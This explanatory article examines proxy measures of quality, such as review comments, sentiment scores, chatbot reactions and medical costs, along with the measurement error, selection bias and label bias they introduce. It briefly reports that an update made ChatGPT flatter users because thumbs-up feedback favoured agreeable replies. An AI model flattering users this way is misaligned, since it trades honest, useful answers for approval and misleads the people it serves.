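# Proxy measures of quality: sentiment, received comments and the selection bias they introduce

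## What does it mean to use a proxy for quality?

A proxy measure of quality is something easy to record that people use in place of a quality they cannot easily observe. The practice is much older than AI. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses income as a stand-in for socioeconomic status and pupils' test scores as a stand-in for good teaching. Builders of AI systems now use proxies on a large scale. A model that reviews code or answers questions learns from a great many examples, and hardly any are reliably labelled for whether the code was sound or the answer good. Builders instead train on the human reactions recorded with the examples, such as a comment, a friendly or irritated tone, a click or a later correction.

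### One code change and its record

Suppose a programmer rewrites the eight lines of an online shop's software that work out refunds. To get the new lines into the shared project, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can discuss before anyone merges it. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what the platform keeps for each one: the comments and reviews, a timeline of activity, the successive versions of the branch and the results of automated tests. The eight lines appear on the page as a diff hunk, one contiguous block of changed lines. (The word comes from diff, a tool for comparing two files; the GNU manual for it defines hunks as groups of differing lines between the stretches that both files share.)

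A colleague reads the hunk and attaches a review comment to a particular line, asking what happens if the customer has already cancelled the order. The programmer edits the line and marks the conversation as resolved. The platform now records that a comment arrived, that its tone was neutral and that the line changed afterwards. It does not record whether anything was wrong with the original eight lines.

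That missing fact is the target, the quality we want to know about. Somebody has to choose it. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) lists logic, functionality, complexity, style and documentation among the things reviewers check, and a change can have sound logic and work correctly but still be hard to read. For the refund code, the target is only whether the change has a fault.

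A proxy is a recorded quantity or event that someone uses in place of the target. The comment's arrival, its tone or the later edit could each serve as one. If a team trains a model to predict the proxy, the proxy becomes a proxy label, the answer that the training process treats as correct. Because a comment either arrives or does not, its arrival is also a proxy event. Notation varies in the technical literature. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the target and Y for the proxy, while *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a software framework from Meta for checking proxies, reverses the two symbols.

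A measure's construct validity is how well it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a matter of degree. Income has some validity as a measure of socioeconomic status because it will usually rank a chief executive above a barista, but it will rank a wealthy artist who earns little far too low. Received comments are a similarly imperfect measure of faults. Reviewers do comment on faults, but they also ask questions and give praise, and GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* invites them to do both. The same concern applies to the tests that researchers use to rank language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when a test's construct validity is low.

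Prevalence is the share of examples that have the property, so if 100 of 1,000 changes have a fault, prevalence is 10%. Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right. If a model flags 80 of the 100 faulty changes and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, its precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. If half of the 1,000 changes had faults and the model erred at the same rates, it would make 400 right calls and 50 wrong ones. Its precision would rise to 89%, but only because faults were more prevalent.

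Both figures refer to the target. A team with only the proxy can calculate the share of changes that drew a comment and the share of the model's flags that fell on commented changes, and can easily report these numbers as if they measured faults. Guerdan and colleagues make the general point that strong results against a proxy are not enough to establish that a model predicts the target.

### Why not label the quality itself?

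Researchers use proxies mostly because measuring quality directly takes so much labour. For Qt, a large open-source project, Li and colleagues cite counts of about 22,000 reviews a month, and of 1,437 reviewers who produced more than a million reviews in four years, or roughly 700 each. To label every change for faults, people with the same skills would have to read it all again, more carefully.

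Chatbot developers face similar costs. They often pay annotators to compare replies and pick the better one, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts a smaller contract for such data at around $500,000. Money does not always help because, as Darmon and colleagues point out, some outcomes are rare or take a long time to appear. A fault in refund code, for example, may well stay hidden until the first customer cancels an order in an unusual way.

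Experts also disagree. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, three expert developers independently labelled the same 60 review comments. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that they always agreed. Expert labels therefore contain some error too. They are still a more direct measure of quality than proxies, because an expert who labels a change for faults is trying to judge its quality, while a reviewer may comment for many other reasons.

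Against all this, proxies cost almost nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe how clicks and copies pile up in a chatbot's logs without anyone having to interrupt a user. Developers can use such records to train a reward model, which is a model that scores outputs and whose score then steers the training or selection of another model's outputs. The commonest kind learns from pairs of replies. If it gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability it assigns to people preferring the first is

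1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives. When the training data are clicks, the score is a proxy for a click, which was already a proxy for whether the reply was any good.

### Three errors that people run together

**Measurement error** is the difference between proxy and target on the same example. The colleague's question about cancelled orders may have had a good answer, in which case the refund code was sound but the comment still marks it as suspect. The reverse happens when a tired reviewer lets a real fault through without comment. With chatbots, the error typically arises when a user rates a reply highly for being pleasant. After withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)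 that user feedback, which in this case included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

Collecting more data fixes only part of this problem. Jacobs and Wallach use height as their example and write each measurement as the true height plus an error. If the errors come from holding the ruler unsteadily, they cancel out over many measurements and the average approaches the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of even a million profiles would be precise but too high. Review comments have the same kind of bias if, for example, reviewers question newcomers' code more readily than equally sound code from experienced contributors.

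**A missing proxy** is a different problem from a wrong one. If nobody commented on a change, a program has no comment to score for tone, so the tone is blank rather than neutral. Most chatbot replies likewise have no rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) gives the rarity of explicit feedback as one reason good preference data is so expensive, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, add that asking users for feedback can be disruptive.

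The trouble starts when someone fills in the blanks. Wang and colleagues model a copied reply as the product of two things,

Y = Y* × T,

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that, and Y is 1 if the user copied it. A copy therefore implies that both were true. The absence of a copy implies much less: the user may have disliked the reply, or may have read it with satisfaction and moved on. A developer who counts every uncopied reply as a bad one has turned a gap in the record into measurement error. The same thing can happen in code review, where a hunk without comments may be one that a reviewer read and approved, or one that everybody scrolled past.

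**Selection bias** arises when the examples in the data differ systematically from those the conclusion or model is applied to. It can occur even when the proxy is right about every example in the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, if reviewers commented on 60 of the faulty changes and no others, an analyst who studied only the commented changes would find a fault rate of 100%, when the rate across all 1,000 is 10%.

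Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions with open conversation in chatbots. People copy good factual answers into their notes, but they rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoyed it. A collection of copied replies will therefore contain many good factual answers but very little good conversation, and a model trained on it will learn little about how to respond when a user just wants to talk.

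Whether missing values lead to selection bias depends on why they are missing. If a server failure deleted half of all review comments at random, the remaining comments would still be typical. Guerdan and colleagues give an example from criminal justice, where a model's developers can observe re-arrest only among defendants whom a judge released on bail. If the judge released some kinds of defendant more readily than others, the defendants with known outcomes differ from the people the model will make predictions about.

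Keeping these errors apart matters in practice because a check for one can miss another. Darmon and colleagues warn that a proxy can look accurate on an unrepresentative labelled sample and still give wrong estimates for the whole population, which the accuracy check would not reveal.

### The same event as label and as filter

Li and colleagues used the same proxy, whether a change had received a comment, for two different purposes in one project. To train a classifier that picks out changes in need of attention, they labelled commented changes as suspicious and uncommented ones as correct. To train a model that writes review comments, they kept only the commented changes.

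The classifier's data include both commented and uncommented changes, with the presence of a comment used as the label. The main danger is measurement error, since some of the "suspicious" changes are fine and some of the "correct" ones are not. For the comment writer, the presence of a comment is instead a filter, because only commented changes enter the data. Even if every comment is apt, the data contain no case in which the right response was to say nothing. A comment writer running on a live project receives all changes, including those that a human reviewer would have left alone.

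Developers can use chatbot data in the same two ways. They can treat a thumbs-up as a label and train a reward model to predict it, or use it as a filter, keeping only the replies that received one and training the next chatbot to imitate them.

The two uses also call for different checks. An expert can find wrong labels in the classifier's data by drawing a sample, reading the code and counting the mistakes. But even if the same expert read every example in the comment writer's data and agreed with every comment, this would reveal nothing about the changes that the filter removed. Checking those requires going back to the full record of pull requests and looking at the changes that received no comments.

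## How are proxies chosen when quality is hard to label?

A team that needs a proxy usually has to choose from what somebody has already recorded. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) is an interview study of how fifteen data scientists in education and health care make that choice. (Bricolage is French for making something out of what is at hand.) The interviewers gave participants a set of features and outcomes to treat as the available data, and asked which outcomes would make better or worse prediction targets for a stated goal. They also asked how participants had known, in past projects, whether the team had picked the "right" target, which is hard to answer because the team has no record of the target to check against.

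### What builders look for

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, are unusually explicit about their criteria. They wanted to know whether users were satisfied with replies from Meta AI, the company's chatbot, so they looked for a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, correlated with longer-term satisfaction, and easy to read as positive or negative. Low cost is a fourth criterion, since it is the main reason to use a proxy at all. They also admit that researchers often choose a signal based on "vibes" and check it later.

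To test whether reactions were linked to longer-term satisfaction, Han and colleagues checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose rate of heart reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. These differences are small. For a user with an even chance of staying, 8% higher odds mean a chance of about 52%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked chatbots might both give more hearts and come back, so it doesn't show that replies good enough to earn a heart make people stay. The researchers still chose hearts, partly because hearts had the strongest link with staying of the three.

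It is hard to find a signal that does well on all four criteria. Whether a user comes back is closer to what a company cares about than a heart is, but each user provides only one data point after perhaps dozens of replies, and it doesn't show which reply made the difference. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals like this are harder to model. Whether a user continues the conversation is recorded for every reply, but people continue both when an answer interests them and when it was wrong and they have to ask again.

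A heart is clearly positive and requires no separate labeling, but only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive one. The researchers' training set included 100,000 replies with hearts, which at that rate would take around 100 million messages to collect. Few companies have that much traffic. A heart also doesn't show whether the user liked the facts or the friendly tone.

### How often people respond

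Developers of automated code reviewers have the same problem with ratings. *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews* (Cirisci, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which programmers rated fewer than 5% of the comments from static analysers, programs that check code without running it. The researchers, who work at Amazon, judged such ratings too sparse and noisy to be useful. Instead, they used a language model to interpret the replies that programmers write under comments from CodeGuru, Amazon's analyser.

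In *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) counted reactions at Google to AutoCommenter, a system that flags departures from the company's coding guidelines. It posts comments during code review and shows warnings in the code editor.

| Signal | Share of items that drew it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer hovers over an editor warning | about 50% | Vijayvergiya and colleagues |
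| Somebody replies to a CodeGuru comment | over 15% | Cirisci and colleagues |
| Somebody clicks a feedback button on an automated review comment | about 10% | Vijayvergiya and colleagues |
| Programmer rates a static analyser's comment | under 5% | Cirisci and colleagues |
| Programmer clicks a feedback button on an editor warning | 2% | Vijayvergiya and colleagues |
| User gives a Meta AI message a heart | about 0.1% | Han and colleagues |

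The percentages aren't strictly comparable because they come from different products. Several people may see a review comment, while a chatbot's message normally has one reader. Reply rates also depend on the kind of comment, and the average was 30% for the 100 CodeGuru rules that fire most often.

More direct signals of quality are often rarer, plausibly because giving them does less for the person who gives them. Programmers at Google hover over a warning to read its full text, so hovering shows interest but not approval. They reply to a comment to settle something with their colleagues. The reply contains more information, but it may accept the advice, reject it or ask what it means. Clicking a thumbs-up button is closer to a verdict on the comment, but it does little for the person who clicks, who could just fix the code and move on. A careful expert judgement is the most direct signal,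 but it hardly ever appears unless somebody asks for it.

When few people respond, the result depends heavily on who they are. Suppose a tool posts 1,000 comments and half of them are useful. Annoyed programmers click thumbs-down on 75 of the useless comments, and pleased ones click thumbs-up on 25 of the useful ones. The response rate is 10%, as it was for Google's review comments. Although every click is correct, an estimate based on the clicks would be that only 25% of the comments are useful, because annoyed programmers were three times as likely to click as pleased ones.

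The team can't tell from the clicks how far off this figure is. The true share could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the 900 comments without clicks were useful, to 92.5%, if all of them were. If half of all comments had drawn clicks in the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 12.5% and 62.5%.

Google had 15 programmers from other teams judge about 370 AutoCommenter comments without seeing the original feedback clicks. They found 60% useful, compared with 54% according to the clicks. The totals are fairly close, but every comment in the sample had already received feedback, so the exercise couldn't show whether the many comments without any were equally useful. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of chat, including personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI. A team that relied on hearts would learn much more about these conversations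 than about others, such as requests for help with a spreadsheet.

### Where a proxy label can go wrong

Guerdan and colleagues divide building a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, a team chooses a recorded quantity to stand for the target. In the prediction step, it trains a model to predict that quantity. The usual test, checking the model against examples held back from training, covers only the prediction step. Teams often take the measurement step without noticing, because picking a column of data as the label already assumes a relationship between that column and the target. Guerdan and colleagues' survey of published methods lists five that combine human and machine decisions and treat the proxy and the target as identical.

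They then identify five sources of bias in proxy labels. *Outcome measurement error* is systematic measurement error, like the overstated heights on dating websites, and it can affect any task. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that tries to hire good employees by training a model to predict performance reviews from résumés. Managers often rate some demographic groups lower than their work deserves. If the company tests the model for fairness against those same reviews, the model may pass while repeating the managers' bias.

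The remaining sources matter when the decision that a model informs can change the outcome. Tutoring, for example, may well change a pupil's exam results, which can produce *intervention effects*. Suppose a school wants to know which pupils would fail without help. In its records, many struggling pupils received tutoring and passed, so a model trained on exam results may rate similar pupils as low-risk, and the school may then not tutor them. The same can happen in code review. If a reviewer's comment leads a programmer to fix the refund code before customers use it, a team that labels changes by later failures will count the original code as sound.

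*Selective labels* arise when an outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions. A child welfare agency, for example, learns whether a case ends in foster care only if it investigates the case. Guerdan and colleagues use the term *selection bias* only when characteristics of the people involved influenced those past decisions. In their bail example, models that predict re-arrest have performed worse for groups whom judges had often denied bail.

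*Confounding* occurs when something outside the data influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, a doctor may look at a heart trace that the model's developers don't have and give a drug to the patients in most danger. If these patients die more often than others, a model without the trace could wrongly link the deaths to the drug.

These problems are common and often occur together. Fawkes and colleagues examined standard fairness research datasets connected to a real decision and found proxy-label bias in 69% and selection bias in 85%. The framework of Guerdan and colleagues covers predictions that support human decisions but not models that generate text, so it fits a classifier that flags code changes better than it fits a chatbot.

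They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which a team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still worry them. A perfect predictor of review comments would still flag sound code that puzzled a reviewer, and it would miss every fault reviewers overlooked. More training data or a better model wouldn't fix these errors, since the predictions are already perfect.

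### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A widely used algorithm in American health care shows how a proxy can do well on all four criteria and still fail. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Insurance claims record spending but not need, and the algorithm's developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs. Cost data are plentiful and cheap to obtain, a dollar figure is easy to read, and sicker patients generally cost more.

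*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm didn't use race and predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

At the score where the hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measures such as blood pressure and the severity of diabetes showed the same pattern. Accurate predictions of cost understated how ill Black patients were because they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely causes of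 this gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments and lower trust in the health system.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but these corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% when the researchers simulated random choices among patients with similar scores.

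The researchers also trained two new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, one to predict total cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the conditions model. The conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A count of conditions is still a proxy and will miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, but it was much closer to what the programme was for.

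The four criteria concern how a proxy behaves on average, so none of them would have revealed the problem. A builder also needs to check whether the gap between proxy and target is larger for some kinds of examples than for others. In code review, newcomers' changes would be an obvious group to check.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more information about each case can backfire when the label is biased. A team might hope to compensate for a biased label this way if no better one is available. The usual advice is to include everything, on the grounds that a model can learn to give unhelpful information little weight.

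Their main example concerns judges who want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts mostly learn about re-arrests, so re-arrest is the proxy for re-offending. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has no effect on how often they offend. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer crimes to end up with the same number of arrests, and is therefore less likely to re-offend. But the police are more likely to catch that person next time. A model trained on arrests will learn to raise the risk estimate for people in that neighbourhood, when it should lower the estimate if the goal is to predict re-offending.

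The 2023 version of *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* contains equations for this example. With the strengths of the effects that the researchers used, and no effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, they are:

past arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × past offending + chance

future arrests = 0.4 × policing + 0.4 × future offending + chance

Past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4. Every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The best prediction of future arrests from past arrests alone is 0.224 × past arrests. With the neighbourhood included, it becomes 0.076 × past arrests + 0.370 × policing. The equations imply the following average squared errors, where lower is better:

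| Prediction based on | Error on re-arrest (proxy) | Error on re-offending (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 |

Adding the neighbourhood to the model clearly improves its predictions of re-arrest, but makes its predictions of re-offending worse than giving everyone the same score. A team that could measure only re-arrests would see the improvement and keep the neighbourhood in the model.

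The general result applies to any proxy Y and target Y\*. Let X be the predictors that both models use, and let Ŷ be the prediction of the fuller model. Then

extra error on the target = improvement on the proxy − 2 × the average of Cov(Ŷ, Y\* | X).

The last term is a covariance that measures whether, among cases with the same X, the fuller model gives higher predictions to those with higher values of the target. In the example, the improvement on the proxy is 0.115 and the covariance is about −0.024, so the extra error is 0.115 + 0.047 = 0.162. Because the improvement on the proxy is never negative, new information reduces the error on the target only if the covariance is positive and large enough to outweigh that improvement.

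A simpler rule applies to a single added predictor with a linear effect. The team should leave it out if, after accounting for the other predictors, its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs. The team should also leave it out if it improves predictions of the proxy but has no remaining correlation with the target. Extra information generally helps when the label's errors are purely random, meaning that the proxy is the target plus noise unrelated to the predictors.

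The rule is hard to use because it depends on the target, which the team usually can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, using real re-arrests but simulated re-offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to re-offend than others of the same age and record, but including it was better if they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to re-offend. They couldn't tell from the arrest data alone which assumption was right.

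Health care allows a firmer test because its records include illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic copy of hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

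A team that uses review comments as a proxy for faults could be misled by information about reviewers. Some reviewers comment on nearly everything, so a measure of reviewer strictness would help predict whether code receives a comment. But if the project assigns reviewers at random, strictness is unrelated to whether the code has a fault. Adding it to a linear model would then improve predictions of comments but worsen predictions of faults.

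## How well does sentiment track quality?

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a piece of writing. For instance, a team might use a program to score the tone of the replies to each review comment, and assume that the comments with friendly replies were good.

The scoring program is a sentiment classifier. The simplest kind uses a dictionary to count the positive and negative words in a text and subtracts one total from the other. This easily goes wrong with text about software, where "kill" and "bug" are ordinary technical terms. Newer classifiers are language models that partly account for context. They typically give a probability for each of three labels, such as 5% positive, 79% neutral and 16% negative. The 79% is the classifier's confidence that the tone is neutral, which doesn't mean that the thing discussed is of middling quality.

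### From tone to merit

A team that treats a sentiment score as a measure of quality assumes that a comment's tone reveals the writer's attitude to the item, that the attitude reflects a judgement of the item's merit, and that the judgement is right.

Suppose the colleague who asked about cancelled orders gets the reply "Oh no, what a horrible mistake, that would have cost us thousands." A classifier would probably score this as negative, although the programmer is grateful for the comment and upset only about the code. Even when tone and attitude match, the attitude may have little to do with the comment's merit. Programmers can resent a comment about spacing while knowing that it is correct, or like a useless one because the reviewer was kind. A sincere, careful judgement can also be mistaken, as when a programmer thanks a reviewer for a fix that later breaks something else.

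Modest error rates at each step add up. Suppose that tone, attitude, judgement and merit can each be only good or bad, that each of the three steps between them holds 90% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Tone then matches merit if no step fails or if two failures cancel out:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.756

Tone would correctly indicate quality about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This figure doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes in identifying tone.

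### Tone is not stance

Political scientists call an attitude towards a particular target a stance, and they have good evidence that stance can differ from tone. The two usually coincide in a film review, because its purpose is to say whether the film was good. But people who support a protest often write angrily about what they are protesting against. Tweets about the 2017 Women's March in the United States were so overwhelmingly supportive that even a negatively worded tweet was more likely to approve of the march than to oppose it.

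Researchers can measure the gap between tone and stance by labelling the same texts for both. In about 7,000 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump, the correlation between the two was 0.51. (The tone labels were rough, as they were based on whether the question asked what made people proud or hopeful or what made them angry or worried.) In hand-labelled tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018, the correlation was only 0.03. Both sides were angry, his opponents about an allegation of sexual assault and his supporters about the delay it caused.

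A more accurate tone classifier doesn't solve this problem. Classifiers are usually judged by their F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases found) and has a maximum of 1. On the Kavanaugh tweets, a language model trained to recognise tone scored 0.95 on tone but did little better than chance on stance. The same kind of model scored 0.94 on stance when trained on stance labels. The choice of label also changed the political conclusion. Support for Kavanaugh rose steeply from liberal to conservative users according to the human stance labels, but the tone classifier found hardly any support among users of any political leaning.

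Many researchers who use sentiment never define it. Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson (2023), in *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces*, examined 38 reviews of the field, which covered 2,275 studies in total. Seven reviews defined sentiment explicitly. Another 20 only implied a meaning, most often opinion but sometimes emotion, attitude or feeling, and the remaining 11 gave a circular definition or no useful one. Individual papers seem to be no better. In AIhub's *A critical survey towards deconstructing sentiment analysis* (2023), two researchers who had surveyed 189 papers reported that only about 3% tried to define sentiment.

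Researchers usually validate a classifier by comparing its labels with people's labels for the same texts. If the people were labelling tone, close agreement shows that the classifier recognises tone, but not whether tone measures anything else. Äyräväinen and colleagues add that researchers use such varied test data that their results are hard to compare, and that a classifier that works on one kind of text may fail on another. For example, general-purpose classifiers have given very inconsistent results on medical text. Readers can't rely on the reviews to catch these problems, because 25 of the 38 didn't assess the quality of the studies they covered.

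### What programmers mean when they reply

In code review too, a comment's sentiment can differ from its stance. If one reviewer rejects a tool's advice and a second replies "I agree", the second reply sounds positive but also rejects the advice. Cirisci and colleagues had to deal with this when they set out to learn from programmers' replies to Amazon's CodeGuru.

In their main example, CodeGuru warned that some code recorded the time without a time zone. A reviewer asked whether this would be easy to change. The programmer compared the output with and without the time zone and saw no benefit for their purposes, so the reviewer approved the code as it was. A standard sentiment classifier scored the conversation as 0.792 neutral and 0.160 negative. These scores describe the tone reasonably well, but they leave out what CodeGuru's developers needed to know. The programmers had accepted that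 the warning was accurate but rejected the fix as unnecessary, so CodeGuru could stop giving this advice on that project.

The researchers therefore replaced positive, neutral and negative with seven labels that describe what the programmers decided. Two experts independently labelled 100 conversations and then resolved their disagreements. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic language model, also summarised each conversation and chose a label for it.

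| Label | Experts' final choice | Claude's choice | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the finding and the fix | 54 | 42 | 38 |
| Accept the finding, confused about the fix | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Accept the finding, reject the fix | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Confused about the finding | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Reject the finding in this context | 15 | 18 | 11 |
| Tool is wrong | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 8 | 5 | 2 |
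| Total | 100 | 100 | 57 |

The two experts initially agreed on 78 conversations, which shows that the task is hard even for people who know the tool. Claude matched their final labels on 57, barely more than the 54 that a program would have matched by always choosing the most common label. Claude and the experts agreed on only two conversations for the label that fits the time-zone example, which is accepting the finding but rejecting the fix.

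The researchers nevertheless concluded that language models can be more accurate than human experts at this task. They had shown experts Claude's reasoning for the 43 disputed conversations, and in 31 of them at least two out of three experts were willing to change the label, which raised agreement to 88. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts had read an argument for Claude's label, and people can find a wrong argument convincing. Claude was also inconsistent, giving the same label in all three runs for only 48 conversations, even on settings meant to minimise randomness.

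Newer models would probably do better, and the seven labels are clearly more useful to a tool's developers than a tone score. The researchers also have a conflict of interest, because they build CodeGuru and the expert labellers came from among them. The finding that programmers fully accepted CodeGuru's advice in 54 of 100 conversations would be more convincing if it came from outsiders.

### Friendly feedback and useful feedback

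Tone can also mislead when the text is the review comment itself. *Assessing Harmful Comments and Specificity in Code Review Feedback at Scale* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the sentiment and specificity of feedback separately. It labelled only harmful feedback "negative", such as personal attacks and harsh language, so ordinary polite criticism counted as neutral. Specificity was based on whether the reviewer had made a concrete suggestion and given reasons. The study collected 204,333 feedback threads from 30 popular open-source projects, where a thread is everything one reviewer wrote on one pull request.

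The researchers tested eleven language models on 500 threads that two students had labelled by hand. The best F1 scores were 0.83 for sentiment and 0.67 for specificity. The sentiment score is high partly because most feedback is easy to classify, as the students had labelled 395 of the threads neutral and only 27 harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers chose for their main analysis, had a precision of 71% on harmful feedback, so almost three in ten of the threads it flagged as harmful were not. Its precision was 52% on a separate set of 300 threads from discussions that moderators had locked as too heated.

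All eleven models mistook firmness for hostility when a reviewer thanked a contributor but closed the pull request for breaking the project's guidelines. Nine missed a reviewer who called a suggestion "horrible", apparently because the remark came 18th in a thread of 19 comments.

When the researchers applied the chosen model more widely, it classed 1.9% of the open-source feedback and 0.6% of a sample from 45 companies as harmful. A harmfulness score therefore can't help a team tell good feedback from bad in the remaining 98% or more, which varies widely in specificity. In the company sample, 29% of threads were highly specific and 46% were either very short or very unspecific. Most of this second group were quick approvals such as "Nice Job" or "LGTM" (looks good to me). An ordinary sentiment classifier would probably score these above a sober explanation of why the refund code fails.

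The two measures overlap somewhat, because vague criticism was one of the reasons for labelling feedback harmful. Each thread went into only one category, with harmful taking priority, so the totals don't show how many harmful threads contained specific advice. Specificity is also only a proxy for usefulness, since a reviewer can be specific, give reasons and still be wrong.

Two of the researchers work for Multitudes, which offers these classifications to software teams. Some of its users were annoyed to see their own feedback marked as negative in red, and the company changed the label to a yellow "needs attention". Users objected less to the specificity labels and sometimes found them more useful. One organisation noticed that a senior programmer was giving more specific feedback than they received, and started a discussion about mentoring.

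### Who bothers to write

Even a perfect measure of sentiment would cover only the people who wrote something, and strong feelings make people more likely to write. On Amazon in 2005, between 72% and 78% of ratings for books, DVDs and videos had four or five stars. There was also a cluster of one-star ratings but very few in between, so the distribution was J-shaped.

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, attribute this shape to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so people who would rate a product low often never buy it. Among buyers, those with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review than those who are delighted or furious. Hu and colleagues conclude that the average rating is a biased estimate of a product's quality.

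An experiment with a music CD supports this explanation. Every participant had to rate the same album, including people who would never have bought or reviewed it. The J shape disappeared and most ratings fell in the middle, with 3% of participants giving five stars and 7% giving one. The average was significantly lower than the album's average on Amazon.

Which kinds of self-selection cause bias depends on whose enjoyment is being estimated. If the target is how much the album's buyers enjoy it, only the silence of buyers with moderate opinions causes bias. The absence of people who never wanted the album also matters when the target is how much a randomly chosen person would enjoy it. A team that scores replies to review comments must likewise decide whether its target is the programmers who normally use the tool or everyone who might use it.

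The pattern extends well beyond Amazon. *The polarity of online reviews* draws on over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and finds that most reviews on most platforms are at the extremes of the rating scale. How extreme they are depends on how selective customers are about what they review, and this selectivity makes the reviews less informative. Buyers' experience can also distort ratings. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, suggest that experienced buyers tend to choose better products and judge them more strictly, so a better product can end up with a lower average rating.

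### Adjusting chatbot rankings for tone

Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, provides evidence on how far the tone of a text produces positive reactions to it. Users type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine each model's place on a widely watched leaderboard.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had already shown that the ranking changed after an adjustment for the length and formatting of replies. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. They then fitted a model of the votes which, in outline, resembles the reward-model formula for pairs of replies but has extra terms for style:

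probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + style_A − style_B))

Here q is a model's underlying quality, and style is a weighted sum of features such as length and tone. The fit estimates the weights and qualities together, so a model that wins mainly because its responses are long or cheerful should get less credit for those wins.

After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive and positive tones had weights of 0.029 and 0.015, while neutral and negative tones had weights of −0.026 and −0.043. Length mattered much more, with a weight of 0.238.

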